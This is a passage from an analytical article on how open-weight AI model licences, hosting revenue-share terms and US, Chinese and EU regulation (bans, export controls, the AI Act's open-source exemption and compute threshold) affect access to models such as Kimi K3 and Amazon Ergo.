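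Early prices are consistent with this effect. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One day's prices are weak evidence, though, because the providers may have copied Moonshot's prices until they knew their own costs, and a shortage of processors would also have discouraged discounts.

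The terms also weaken the protection customers get from having a choice of hosts. Under Apache 2.0, a customer unhappy with one host can move to another, which needs nobody's approval to offer the model. If every large host needs the developer's agreement, the developer can refuse a competitor or withhold a renewal. Customers who run the model on their own machines for internal use remain independent.

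These conditions don't always favour the more powerful company. If Microsoft paid Moonshot 30 per cent, money would move from one of the largest cloud companies to a start-up that trains models, which could reduce concentration in training but raise hosting prices. By contrast, when Amazon applies its condition to a host with $25 million in revenue, a very large company gains control over a small competitor. The Llama licence avoided that outcome because its limit applied only to very large companies.

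### The developers' case for charging

Developers can reply that they would release fewer open models without this income. Training costs keep rising, and a host that pays the developer nothing can charge less for the finished model than the developer does. Interconnected finds Moonshot's wish for revenue understandable for this reason, especially since the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

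Moonshot also has practical reasons to release its models openly but charge for hosting them. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened later generations. A hosting fee lets it keep the publicity and extra capacity that open release brings while collecting some of the revenue. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud platforms. One partner is the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International, which did not disclose the terms.

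Hosting fees would have to grow large to pay for research. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D computing in the year to June 2025. To collect that much from a 30 per cent share, a developer would need outside hosts to sell $720 million of access to its models in a year. By comparison, Moonshot's own revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026. Hosting fees could still help a great deal without covering all research spending, or persuade investors that open models can make money.

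The record only partly supports the argument. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after it introduced the hosting condition, but it had also published several Kimi K2 models without it. Alibaba used a revenue limit for Qwen3.8-Max in August but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, so the possibility of charging hosts was evidently not enough to make it publish again.

Amazon and Meta have a weaker financial case for restricting hosting, because neither needs hosting fees to train a model. Amazon's condition makes more sense as protection for its cloud business. Without it, Google and Microsoft would rent out Ergo after Amazon had paid to develop it, which would weaken Amazon's main commercial reason for publishing the model. A restriction can therefore encourage a release even when the developer doesn't need the fee.

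### The American debate

US officials reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and American companies disagreed about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied to shut the models out, while Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft defended access to open models.

Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer. But the government accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation the same month, and on 2 December The Rundown AI, citing Wired, still described possible restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Businesses choosing between Kimi and Ergo therefore have to consider the chance that Washington will reverse its decision.

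The US government has several ways to act without a new law. Interconnected discusses the ICTS rule, which lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if the transactions threaten national security. The department has seldom used the rule. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would forbid Americans from doing business with the company.

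Both measures work better against a host with a contract than against someone who just downloaded a file. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export-control expert, argues that a free download might count as an exempt transfer of information, and that it isn't clear whether courts would let the government prohibit it. A revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction. Moonshot has therefore made its model easier to ban by asking American hosts to sign one, as Interconnected points out.

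A ban would leave Ergo as the best open model available to American customers, nearly doubling the lag they faced on 3 December. It would also reduce the money Moonshot has for its next model, because Moonshot reaches American business customers mainly through large American clouds. That could slow progress for users in other countries too, even though the ban would not apply to them.

A ban could also encourage American companies to publish, because they would have fewer competitors. But if Ergo faced no strong rival, Amazon would have less reason to publish a better successor.

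### Copies that people already have

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Anyone who expects a ban can therefore download a copy before the ban takes effect, and officials would struggle to find that copy afterwards.

When a model is so large that most people rent access to it, regulators can restrict its use more easily than its possession, because they can order hosts to stop offering it. But hardly any rule could reach everyone who uses a model like Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop.

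Large companies would probably obey a ban even if officials couldn't detect violations, because they are audited and have government contracts to protect. Existing copies would then remain available mainly to individuals, researchers, people abroad and anyone willing to break the rule, while the businesses with the most to spend would return to closed models or American open ones. A banned model might therefore stop competing in the market even though thousands of copies still exist.

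Restrictions on new releases are more effective than restrictions on models already released, because the developer has to cooperate only once. If a government persuades a company not to publish its next model, nobody outside the company will have a copy.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore not cover Kimi K3 and the other models that Chinese companies had already published.

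Future releases are less certain, because an exemption for public technology can't cover an unpublished model. If the developer has to apply for even a simplified licence, officials could delay or refuse the release. The effect would depend on which models the final list covers and how quickly the commerce ministry handles applications. The ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

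A long wait for a licence would add to a model's lag at release, but a short, predictable review would matter much less because Chinese developers already wait a week or more before publishing.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore find it simpler to sell a new model from servers at home than to let foreign hosts run it. However, the easier licensing for open-source exports would encourage open release. Which effect is stronger will depend on how officials apply the rules, which were still in draft in early December.

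American and Chinese restrictions could also combine to cut customers off from the strongest open models, even without any agreement between the two governments. For example, Washington might stop American hosts from signing contracts with Moonshot while Beijing required permission for each new release.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It also exempts developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there if their models are open-source. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

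To qualify for the exemption in Europe, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines disqualify models whose licences limit the number of users or require separate commercial licences, so a developer that uses licence terms to earn money from hosts can lose the exemption. Muse Glimmer's licence should therefore qualify, while the terms of Kimi K3, Ergo, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open appear not to.

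The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence, so the strongest models may not qualify. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering. The earlier formula of six operations per active parameter per token gives an estimate of how much training text would take a model past the threshold.

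| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 39.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30.3 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16.0 trillion |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which puts it about 3 per cent below the EU AI Act's compute threshold before its later stages of training. The Act counts those stages too, so V4-Pro has probably passed the threshold. Kimi K3 would have passed it with half as much text. Training runs have grown since the EU chose the threshold, so the exemption increasingly helps small models that already face few obstacles.

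The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they develop them, and lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. A Chinese start-up with no European office might ignore a fine, but European hosts and business customers would hesitate to rely on its models. Developers can also exclude European companies from their licences. Meta's Llama 4 licence withheld rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the EU. European customers could then have fewer open models to choose from than Americans do, even if every developer kept publishing.
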